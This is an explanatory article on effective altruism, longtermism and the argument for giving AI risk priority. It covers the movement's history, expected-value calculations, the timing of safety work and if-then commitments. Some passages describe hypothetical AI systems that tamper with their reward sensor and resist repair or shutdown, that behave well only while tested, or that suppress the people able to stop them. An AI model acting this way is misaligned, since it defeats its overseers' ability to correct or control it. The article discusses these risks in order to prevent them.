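# Effective altruism, longtermism and AI risk: the case for planning and cooperation, and its critics

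## Effective altruism, longtermism and the turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time, and try to act on what they find. It took shape between about 2007 and 2011, and its early supporters mostly donated to charities that fight poverty and disease in poor countries. Today many members rank advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at or near the top of their priorities, because they think it could cause a catastrophe within decades or determine how the long-term future goes. Others still work on malaria or the treatment of farmed animals, and not all of them welcome the turn to AI.

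### From a duty to give to a movement

The philosophical starting point is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, while refugees were starving in East Bengal. Singer assumed that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and proposed that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. His argument needed only a weaker principle, that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death.

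Singer stressed that acting on this harmless-looking principle would change our lives, because it takes no account of distance or of how many other people could help. A stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim on us as a neighbour's child. Singer considered the objection that nobody owes more than £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone gave that much. He answered that not everyone gives £5, so a person who gives more prevents more suffering. In his view, giving to famine relief is a duty rather than an act of generosity, and it is wrong to spend the money on clothes we do not need.

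Singer's principle does not tell a donor which charity to choose. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, grew out of that question. GiveWell's *Our Story* describes eight friends in the finance industry who researched charities in their spare time and found that useful information was rarely public. They asked private foundations to share what they knew, but the foundations refused. In 2007 two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began doing the research full-time. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid, told the news agency AFP that earlier attempts to evaluate charities had focused on measures such as overhead and executive pay, whereas GiveWell and others asked how much good a charity was doing.

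Around the same time, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, did a similar calculation for his own life. According to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he worked out that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24. If he earned a professor's salary and lived as modestly as a student, he could pay for some 42,000 cures over his lifetime. In November 2009 he, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. By the organization's own count, 64 people joined within a year and pledged $21 million between them. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which is named after the number of hours in a working life and advises people on careers that do good.

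The two Oxford groups wanted to register as a single charity, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted on a name and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the Centre's *Our history*, the term "effective altruism" was a by-product of that process, and the organisers had not expected the public to take it up.

MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, later defined the term as both an intellectual project, working out what use of a given amount of resources does the most good, and a practical project, acting on the answers. By "the good" he tentatively means well-being, with everyone's counting equally. Unlike Singer, he does not include a duty in his definition. In his 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% opposed a definition that required any sacrifice, and he thought a definition without a duty would be useful to people with many different moral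 views. Ordinary members were closer to Singer. Of 1,843 respondents to a 2017 survey, 56.5% called effective altruism a duty or obligation and 37.7% an opportunity, although two years earlier, when "both" was an option, 42% had picked it. Community members chose whether to respond, and MacAskill calls such figures suggestive rather than definitive.

To compare causes as different as malaria and nuclear war, members use three tests: importance (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how few resources it gets) and tractability (how much extra work would help). One common way to make them precise is as a product:

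good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The factors correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. An extra million dollars a year increases spending by 10% in a field that spends ten million, but by only 0.01% in one that spends ten billion. Effective altruists therefore often choose fields that few other people fund. A huge, neglected problem can still score badly if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

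This method led to three broad causes. Richard Chappell, a University of Miami philosopher who supports the movement, listed them for AFP as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and called the last the most controversial. MacAskill, a founder of the movement, says that in 2016 alone the community protected 6.5 million children from malaria, spared 360 million hens from cages, and helped make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research.

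### Longtermism and the vocabulary of AI risk

Singer denied that distance in space matters morally. MacAskill and others also deny that distance in time matters, so they think a person who will live a thousand years from now counts as much as a person alive today. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill and Ord coined the word around 2017.

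In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the version of longtermism that makes the long-term future the top priority. Thornley, in his *Summary* of the paper, divides this view into an "axiological" claim, which ranks today's actions mainly by their far-future effects, and a "deontic" claim that we ought to choose accordingly. A person could accept the claim about value and still reject the duty, for example because she thinks she owes more to people close to her.

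Longtermists worry most about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Longtermism also includes other programmes. The economist Tyler Cowen argues for faster economic growth because it would make later generations richer, and MacAskill has written about lasting changes in moral values, with the abolition of slavery as his example. People can also fear extinction without being longtermists, because it would kill everyone now alive.

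Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, draws the same distinction, using "transformative" for the scale and speed of the change in the world and "general" for the versatility of the system. AI that could only do scientific research might be transformative without being general. In a later note, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Karnofsky worked, stressed how extreme a change it had in mind, because people also call much smaller changes "transformative".

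Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and the fear is that people could not correct or stop one that was much more capable than they are.

### How AI entered the movement

This fear came largely from a neighbouring community of self-described rationalists, which grew up from the early 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and, later, LessWrong. Its members wanted to reason more clearly and worried about misaligned AI. Their best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. His institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied how to prevent this. The phrase "effective altruism" also appeared in these circles before people in Oxford adopted it. In 2003 a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about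 future technology, used it and described work on the "singularity" (the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence) as the most effective kind of altruism. It is unclear whether anyone in Oxford had seen this.

The two groups mixed early on. Staff from GiveWell and Giving What We Can attended the first EA Summit, near San Francisco in 2013, as did staff from MIRI. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 813 people counted themselves as members. They could choose more than one cause, and 71% supported work on global poverty, while 54% chose at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. MIRI came fourth among their charities, behind three that GiveWell recommended. At least a large minority of members therefore had both concerns from the start, so the movement did not simply convert from poverty to AI later on.

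The second concern gained weight after 2014. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how hard it might be to control machines much more intelligent than humans. According to the EA Forum article, the book drew many effective altruists to AI safety, and Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis on the far future had a similar effect for longtermism.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *About Us* names the couple as its main funders. It became a separate organisation in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Until 2014 GiveWell had funded only global health and development. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make potential risks from advanced AI a major priority that year, on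 the view that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The same year 80,000 Hours moved AI to the top of its list of pressing problems.

Effective altruism's members also shifted toward the long-term future, though more slowly. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty, and 54% (a little under a quarter of all respondents) had switched to the long-term future or catastrophic risks. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) then brought the argument to a wider public. *The Precipice* surveys existential risks and estimates the probability of each, while *What We Owe the Future* makes the general case for longtermism.

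The turn to AI also changed what the movement asked of people. Early on, many members favoured "earning to give", which meant taking a high-paid job in finance or technology and donating much of the salary. Leading organisations played this down from about 2015. By then, billionaires had committed large sums, and AI safety in particular needed skilled people more than money, so career advice became more important. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, also later became a major billionaire donor.

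In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its active effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. Its staff wrote in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. They also saw a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms settle, and thought they could help more people take it. The organisation had already ranked AI first among causes for nine years, but it would now do little or no research into careers in other causes, and less to build the effective altruism community. It would keep its older articles online. Its staff conceded that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and described the decision as a bet that might not succeed.

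### A movement with several priorities

The latest detailed figures on members' views come from the 2024 EA Survey, in which about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. Roughly 70% of respondents called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and roughly the same share said this of global health and poverty. AI risk was a top priority for 35%, global health for 30%, animal welfare for 21%, and biosecurity (work against dangerous pandemics) for 15%. Rethink Priorities, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, found that only 19% placed mental health in the top two categories, while respondents were split on climate change. At least half still thought that every cause on the list should get significant resources. As in 2017, respondents chose whether to answer, so they may differ from other members.

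Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes, giving on average about 37% to near-term work for humans, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term work for animals. Those who described themselves as highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while the less engaged gave 29.7% and 45.8% respectively. The people who run organisations and speak at conferences are presumably among the more engaged, which may be one reason the movement looks more preoccupied with AI from outside than its membership as a whole is.

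Support for longtermism is weaker than support for work on AI. Respondents were on average neutral about the statement that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, with answers clustered at opposite ends of the scale. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which reports on another survey, describes the effective altruists in its sample as seemingly lukewarm about longtermism. In the 2024 survey, those who rated AI risk highly also tended to endorse the long-term statement, and they gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes as other respondents did. But many members evidently rank AI near the top of their priorities without thinking that the far future outweighs everything else. Some expect dangerous AI within a decade or so, which would make concern for people now alive reason enough to work on it.

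The movement's leaders described a similar mixture in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), published on 9 November after weeks of hostile press and a White House memo against the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health and development has received much more money for many years. That fits the last funding breakdown given in the EA Forum's history, though it is now four years old. In 2022, longtermism and existential risk together received 34.3% of the movement's funding.

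Robinson said the movement was "on an up" after several difficult years and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, said the movement was large enough to be having a real influence on the world, and thought it was good that it has no leader. Neither gave a membership figure, but in 2019 the researcher David Moss estimated that it had between 4,700 and 10,000 members, about 2,300 of them highly engaged.

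Effective altruism, longtermism, rationalism and AI safety have many people in common, and outsiders often treat them as the same thing. Longtermism is a moral view, and an effective altruist can reject it and give only to malaria charities. Rationalism is a community with its own writers and websites, mainly interested in how to think. AI safety is a field of research and policy, and an engineer can work in it only because she wants her company's product to work as intended. Individuals are harder to classify. AFP describes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as a key figure in effective altruism's early days, but he now distances himself from it. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the New York conference, said the movement's interest in AI had put him off at first, but he had since decided he was wrong.

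People inside and outside the movement disagree about whether the size of the future, or the nearness of the danger, justifies putting AI risk ahead of harms that people suffer now. They also disagree about how far anyone can prepare for a technology that does not exist yet, using forecasts that may be wrong. Many effective altruists want AI companies and states to cooperate rather than race, and want altruists with different values to cooperate too, but sceptics doubt that rivals would keep such bargains. Critics also ask who gave a few thousand people, backed by a handful of very rich donors, influence over a technology that affects everyone.

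## The longtermist argument for giving AI risk priority

Longtermists who rank AI first among the world's problems reason roughly as follows:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive today.
2. There may be a very large number of them.
3. Some things we can do now would change how well they live, or whether they live at all, and the change would last.
4. Influencing the development of advanced AI is one of the most effective of these things.
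5. So people who want to do as much good as possible should give AI risk a very high priority.

Steps 1 to 3 apply to any catastrophe that would permanently damage humanity's prospects, such as a huge asteroid impact. Only step 4 is about AI. It is a claim about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much people could do to prevent it.

### The size of the future

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between the first and second outcomes is larger than the difference between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was much larger, because killing everyone would also end a history that could continue for another billion years.

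To estimate this loss, Bostrom assumes that the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and that a billion people can live on it at any time, which leaves room for at least 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. He also estimates 10⁵² lives for a future in which minds run on computers across the reachable universe, but his conclusion does not depend on this figure.

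This leads him to a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He presents it as an aid to setting priorities and accepts that there are other moral aims.

Greaves and MacAskill are more cautious about the numbers. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, they expect about 10¹⁴ future people. Settling the solar system would raise this to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶. Even a small chance of a very large future can greatly raise the expected number of people. For example, suppose someone expects 10 billion people per century for a million years, but sees a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years. Including that 1% chance makes the expected number about a hundred times larger.

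On this basis, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They understand why a reader might distrust a figure that comes mostly from small chances of space settlement or conscious machines, so they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure excludes both possibilities.

All of these calculations give a future life the same weight as a present one. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument fails if we discount future well-being at even a modest rate simply because it comes later. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. They report that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

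The sums also depend on the assumption that adding happy people to the world is good, which many people doubt. Bostrom therefore offers reasons that do not require adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams saw the future of humanity as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty, and Bostrom suggests that we may have a duty to hand on what our ancestors left us. These are reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe, but a donor cannot use them to work out how many malaria deaths to accept in order to prevent one. Bostrom concedes that the priority of preventing such a catastrophe may vary a good deal between moral theories.

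### Effects that last

A large future matters to a donor only if the donor can affect it. The effects of most of our actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the worry that this is true of all our actions.

Their answer is the persistent state, a condition that would last an extremely long time once the world was in it. Suppose the world could soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other. Making the better one more likely would then have effects that do not fade. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Humanity's survival is also one if, as they argue, it can be expected to continue for a very long time.

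They defend strong longtermism, the claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to begin about 100 years from now.

To defend this claim, they only need to find one kind of spending whose far-future benefits are many times greater than the best near-future benefits, and which does no net harm in the near future. Their near-future benchmark is bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000 on GiveWell's 2020 figures, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare the bednets with three ways of reducing existential risk. The table gives their estimates of the far-future benefit of $100, in lives or the equivalent, for each assumption about the number of future people.

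| Spending | 10¹⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10²⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

With 10¹⁴ future people, only work on AI is more cost-effective than bednets, by a factor of 4,000. But the evidence for the AI figure is the weakest of the three. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth and what it costs to look for them. For pandemics, published estimates of the extinction risk over the next century already range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and estimate that spending $1 billion would reduce that chance by at least 1% in relative terms.

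### Why AI in particular

The case for prioritizing AI over other existential risks depends on how permanent the damage would be, how likely it is, and how few people work to prevent it.

Advanced AI might cause extinction, as an engineered virus might, but it could also permanently set the course of the future even if humanity survived. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. In one, an AI system that can improve itself becomes far more capable than humans, gathers resources to pursue its aims, and removes or permanently suppresses the people who might stop it. In the other, an authoritarian government gets such a system first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers would make rebellion or a coup impossible, and the ruler could hand power to an AI successor that had the same goals, would not age, and could copy itself.

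Such a world might contain a huge population, which makes the argument less dependent on disputed views about extinction. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody. On their view, people who never exist because of extinction have lost nothing. But if many people will live in either case, it is better that they live well than under a permanent tyranny. Similarly, someone who thinks the future will probably be bad may want to improve it even if they have no wish to prolong it. Bostrom includes such outcomes in his definition of existential catastrophe and calls them "flawed realization". One of his examples is a rich, technically advanced civilisation of machines without conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy it.

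The best-known estimate of the probability is from Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 6 from any cause. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives his figures for nuclear war and climate change as about 1 in 1,000 each. These two figures cover only outcomes from which humanity would never recover. Ord thinks the chance that either kills billions of people is much higher.

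Ord's figure of 1 in 10 is a degree of belief, since nobody can derive it from past frequencies. Bostrom illustrates this kind of probability with an empty cave, which is unsafe for you to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warnings that readers should not treat his numbers as completely objective or precise, and that he means them to show the right order of magnitude. He says each could easily be three times too high or too low. He also assumes that people will make serious efforts to reduce the risks, and thinks the total risk would be about twice as high if they did not. He accepts that the evidence on AI is far from conclusive, but argues that a sceptic who put the risk at 1 in 100 should still treat it as a key global priority. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he later reviewed how AI and other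 major risks had changed since his book.

Greaves and MacAskill cite two surveys, one of 352 leading AI researchers and one of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median answer in both was 5%, lower than Ord's figure, though people who attend such a conference are more likely than most to think the risks are high. In their own calculation, Greaves and MacAskill deliberately use a low figure of 0.1%, a hundredth of Ord's.

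Greaves and MacAskill pointed out in 2021, as evidence of neglect, that only one major foundation, Open Philanthropy, made AI risk a key focus, and that it spent under $30 million a year on it. That figure dates from 2020, and the case for extra spending weakens as other funders contribute more. They say that neglect is crucial to their argument, and they are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best projects for the long-term future.

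### A worked example

Suppose that spending $1 billion lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. The money has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

For comparison, Singer's 2026 newspaper column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* cites GiveWell as saying that donors have given over $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends. GiveWell estimates that this money will save more than 340,000 lives, which works out at about $7,600 per life. On these assumptions, reducing the risk of extinction costs about a sixth as much per life saved, even if we ignore people not yet born.

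Adding future people changes the scale of the answer:

| Who counts | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people now alive | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10¹⁴ future people | 10 billion | 10 cents |
| 10¹⁸ future people | 100 trillion | a thousandth of a cent |
| 10²⁴ future people | 10²⁰ | a hundred-billionth of a dollar |

Every line in the table depends on the assumption that $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill assume a tenth of that, 0.001 points. The cost per living person saved then rises to $12,500, and GiveWell's charities are the better choice for someone who counts only people alive today. At about 0.0016 points, reducing the risk and giving to GiveWell's charities cost the same per life saved.

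Whether 0.01 points is a modest assumption depends on how large the risk is. If Ord is right that AI carries a 10% risk, the money has to remove only a thousandth of it, but if the risk is 0.1%, the money has to remove a tenth. Someone who accepted both Ord's probability and Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk would conclude that the money saves 8 million living people in expectation, at $125 each. These inputs are all judgments, and nobody can test them in a trial the way researchers have tested bednets.

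The far-future version of the argument leaves much more room for error. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, $1 billion would still do better than GiveWell's average if it lowered the risk by about a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Greaves and MacAskill could have overestimated the effect of the money by a factor of several thousand, and their conclusion would still hold.

They give an example of numbers that would defeat the argument: 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% risk from AI, and spending that removes only 0.001% of that risk per $1 billion. They consider this combination unreasonable, but acknowledge that the question is contentious. Critics object to relying on such uncertain or tiny probabilities at all.

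### The case from present lives alone

For some effective altruists, the first line of the table is reason enough to give AI risk priority. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the movement, complained that its members kept introducing AI risk by discussing the moral status of people in the year 30,000. He cited a report by Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He wrote that if the report is right, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and that people can worry about this without accepting any disputed philosophy.

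Alexander did a similar calculation. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through GiveWell-style charities. He did not think longtermists were asking for $30 million for so small a chance, because nobody can reliably estimate such small probabilities and the money could probably achieve much more. He concluded that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagree in practice. Neel Nanda had made much the same point on the EA Forum, and the journalist Matthew Yglesias also argued, in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, that existential risk matters whether or not one accepts longtermism.

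Singer says he has often criticised the attention that some effective altruists give to extinction by AI. But he now writes that controlling AI to prevent extremely serious harm, even harm that humanity would survive, is no longer a long-term question. He does not say that controlling AI should take priority over global poverty.

This shorter argument works only if the danger is both near and large. Most of today's 8 billion people will have died of other causes by 2100, so a catastrophe that year would kill far fewer of them. One commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that a risk of 1 in 1,000 over the next thirty years would still be among the most important problems for a longtermist, but not clearly so for someone who discounts the future at 5% a year. The commenter also thought the arguments for a much higher probability were brittle. A person who gives up longtermism therefore has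 to be more confident in the forecasts to give AI risk priority.

Longtermism also affects how much to spend. Donors presumably take the cheapest opportunities first, so each further billion buys a smaller reduction in risk. Someone who counts only living people should move to malaria charities once $1 billion buys less than about 0.0016 points. A longtermist would keep funding risk reduction far beyond that point, but even sympathetic philosophers have not settled how far. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of the view, which falls short of a case for much larger investment. They reach no firm conclusion about whether the minimal or the expansive version is more plausible.

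Longtermists and people who fear only for their own lives also differ over which outcomes to prevent. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill said that much of the future's expected value could be lost even if researchers solve alignment, because people might use AI to lock in bad values. Someone who fears only for her own life has less reason to work on that problem. MacAskill warned that she might even want to speed AI up if she thought the risk was small and hoped the technology would let her live forever. And if progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined out of fear for themselves might move on to other things.

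Other commenters gave examples from outside AI, such as a refuge that keeps a few thousand people alive through a pandemic. It does little for the billions who die, so it is a poor investment for someone who counts only the present population, but it could preserve humanity's future. Longtermists also want to reduce existential risk permanently, whereas a person concerned with her own lifetime only needs it to stay low for a few decades. One commenter imagined a choice between switching on a very beneficial AI now, with a tiny chance that it kills everyone, and waiting a hundred years for one a thousand times safer. People who care only about the present generation would switch it on, since they would not live to see the safer version, while longtermists would wait.

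## The case for preparing before advanced AI arrives

Someone can accept that AI risk deserves priority and still think it is too early to do much about it. According to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on the EA Forum, Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Nobody had built a turbojet by then, so engineers could hardly have known what would go wrong with one. The post argues that rules have to be in place in advance because technology can advance suddenly. Another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might make AGI possible after a few months of training. Effective altruists add that it takes years to train the people who could do the work.

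### Karnofsky's reasons in 2016

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was making AI a major priority so early. He was only fairly confident in his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He found surveys of AI researchers of little use because most respondents seemed to answer without much thought. He relied more on long conversations about the remaining technical obstacles with three junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

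Karnofsky called a 20-year timescale urgent for a philanthropist, because donors had often waited a very long time for results, especially when they funded the gradual growth of organisations and research fields. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have funded the work, but as a lower priority.

His biggest reservation was tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a hundred years away, and he wrote that work on such a distant and poorly understood technology "could easily be futile". He had once thought AI would change so much in the meantime that any technical work done now would be irrelevant. He gave this argument less weight after he began to take a 20-year timeline seriously and researchers told him about problems they could already study.

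One of these problems concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. DeepMind had trained such a system to play Atari games, with the score as the reward. A more capable system that acted in the real world might discover that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that records it. It would then have a reason to stop people from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. The system might behave well in every test and start tampering only later, when it knew enough about the world. Researchers could start looking for designs without this flaw long before anyone built a system capable of exploiting it.

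Karnofsky also thought it would be easy to do harm. In his view, publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage, which could lead governments to regulate too early. He expected such regulation to slow the development of useful systems or drive research abroad, and AI researchers who opposed it might then refuse to discuss the risks.

He also worried that his advisers and other effective altruists were reinforcing each other's views. Open Philanthropy therefore asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, and spoke with 25. It found fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk, so these conversations are weak evidence about opinion in the field.

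### When work is worth most

Two years earlier, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord had considered when an hour of work on an existential risk does the most good. One reason to wait is that we see the distant future poorly. A person who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may learn afterwards that another risk was larger, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done now rather than later.

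Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner means less effort is wasted. A person who learns a skill early has longer to use it. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, because new members recruit others, and Ord thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Near-sightedness matters less here, since people and money can move to whichever problem turns out to be important.

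Some research also has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding people at the last minute would not help much. Ord was least sure of this point, and the examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

Suppose a researcher has 20 years before advanced AI arrives. Her research is worth a tenth of a unit a year for the first ten years, when she is likely to choose the wrong problem, and one unit a year for the last ten. If she does research throughout, she produces 11 units. If she instead spends the first ten years training five people, and all six then do research for the last ten, they produce 60. Even if only one of the five stays in the field, the total is 20.

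If AI arrives after ten years, her trainees will be ready just as it comes, too late to contribute, whereas she could have produced ten units by doing research herself. Training others is therefore the better choice only if enough time is left.

Ord assumed that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey in which the median expert gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave it an even chance by 2050. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on setting the field's direction and expanding it, with more of the specific research to come later. He still wanted some early research, to find out whether the risk was credible and to attract academics. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast might lose its values or collapse.

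The same reasoning leads to different advice when people expect AI sooner. In 2025 MacAskill calculated that if a typical member of a student group is 20 and needs about three years before contributing to AI safety, a student who joined that year would start in 2028 at the earliest. On his median forecast, that would leave only a few years of useful work.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how altruists divide the work among themselves. Some could prepare for AI that arrives in three years, for example, while others train students who would only be useful in fifteen.

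### Fields, forecasts and protective technology

Open Philanthropy planned to build up the field through grants to existing groups, academic centres, workshops and fellowships. Karnofsky thought it would be useful to have more technically trained people considering the risks, even if their first projects came to nothing.

People can use forecasts to judge how long they have and what to look out for. Karnofsky wanted policy experts to work through several scenarios, and AI researchers to help them identify signs that a particular scenario was becoming more likely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now publishes regular updates on when it expects powerful AI. Its 10 November 2026 update was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress that would follow if AI systems did the work of improving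 AI. As "After All" suggests, these estimates can move back and forth, which is a reason to prefer plans that would work for a range of dates.

Another approach is to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones arrive. Some of these don't involve AI. Karnofsky points out that strict enough controls on materials and on technologies such as DNA synthesis might prevent a terrorist from making a biological weapon even with expert advice. Forethought, a small research group that MacAskill helped to start in 2024, wants to speed up the development of AI tools that improve people's judgment, help groups find and pursue shared goals, or address particular risks. In *Our research*, its list of publications, Forethought proposes collecting the data such tools need, making them easier to adopt, and reserving computing power for research on them. General progress in AI limits how much sooner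 the tools could arrive, but Forethought thinks even a small head start could be decisive.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take stated precautions, or to stop, if an AI system shows a stated dangerous capability. Transformer, a news site about AI, credits the idea to METR (a group that tests AI models), the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, among others. The idea is appealing because people can agree to it without agreeing on when the danger will come. Those who expect the capability next year can expect real precautions soon, even though the commitment requires little more than some tests if the capability never arrives, as others believe.

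In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the foreign-policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) works through an example of such a commitment, with a trigger, a test and a response.

The trigger is an AI model that can act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person who has a university education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model meets this condition if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe.

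The ideal test would be to have novices attempt the dangerous task with and without the model, but that is too dangerous. Researchers could instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. That is slow and expensive, so the most common tests in 2024 only checked how well a model answered questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these tests probably cannot replace an expert, but one that does well may have memorised the answers. Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. Developers can therefore leave a margin by acting when the tests suggest that a model is nearing the trigger.

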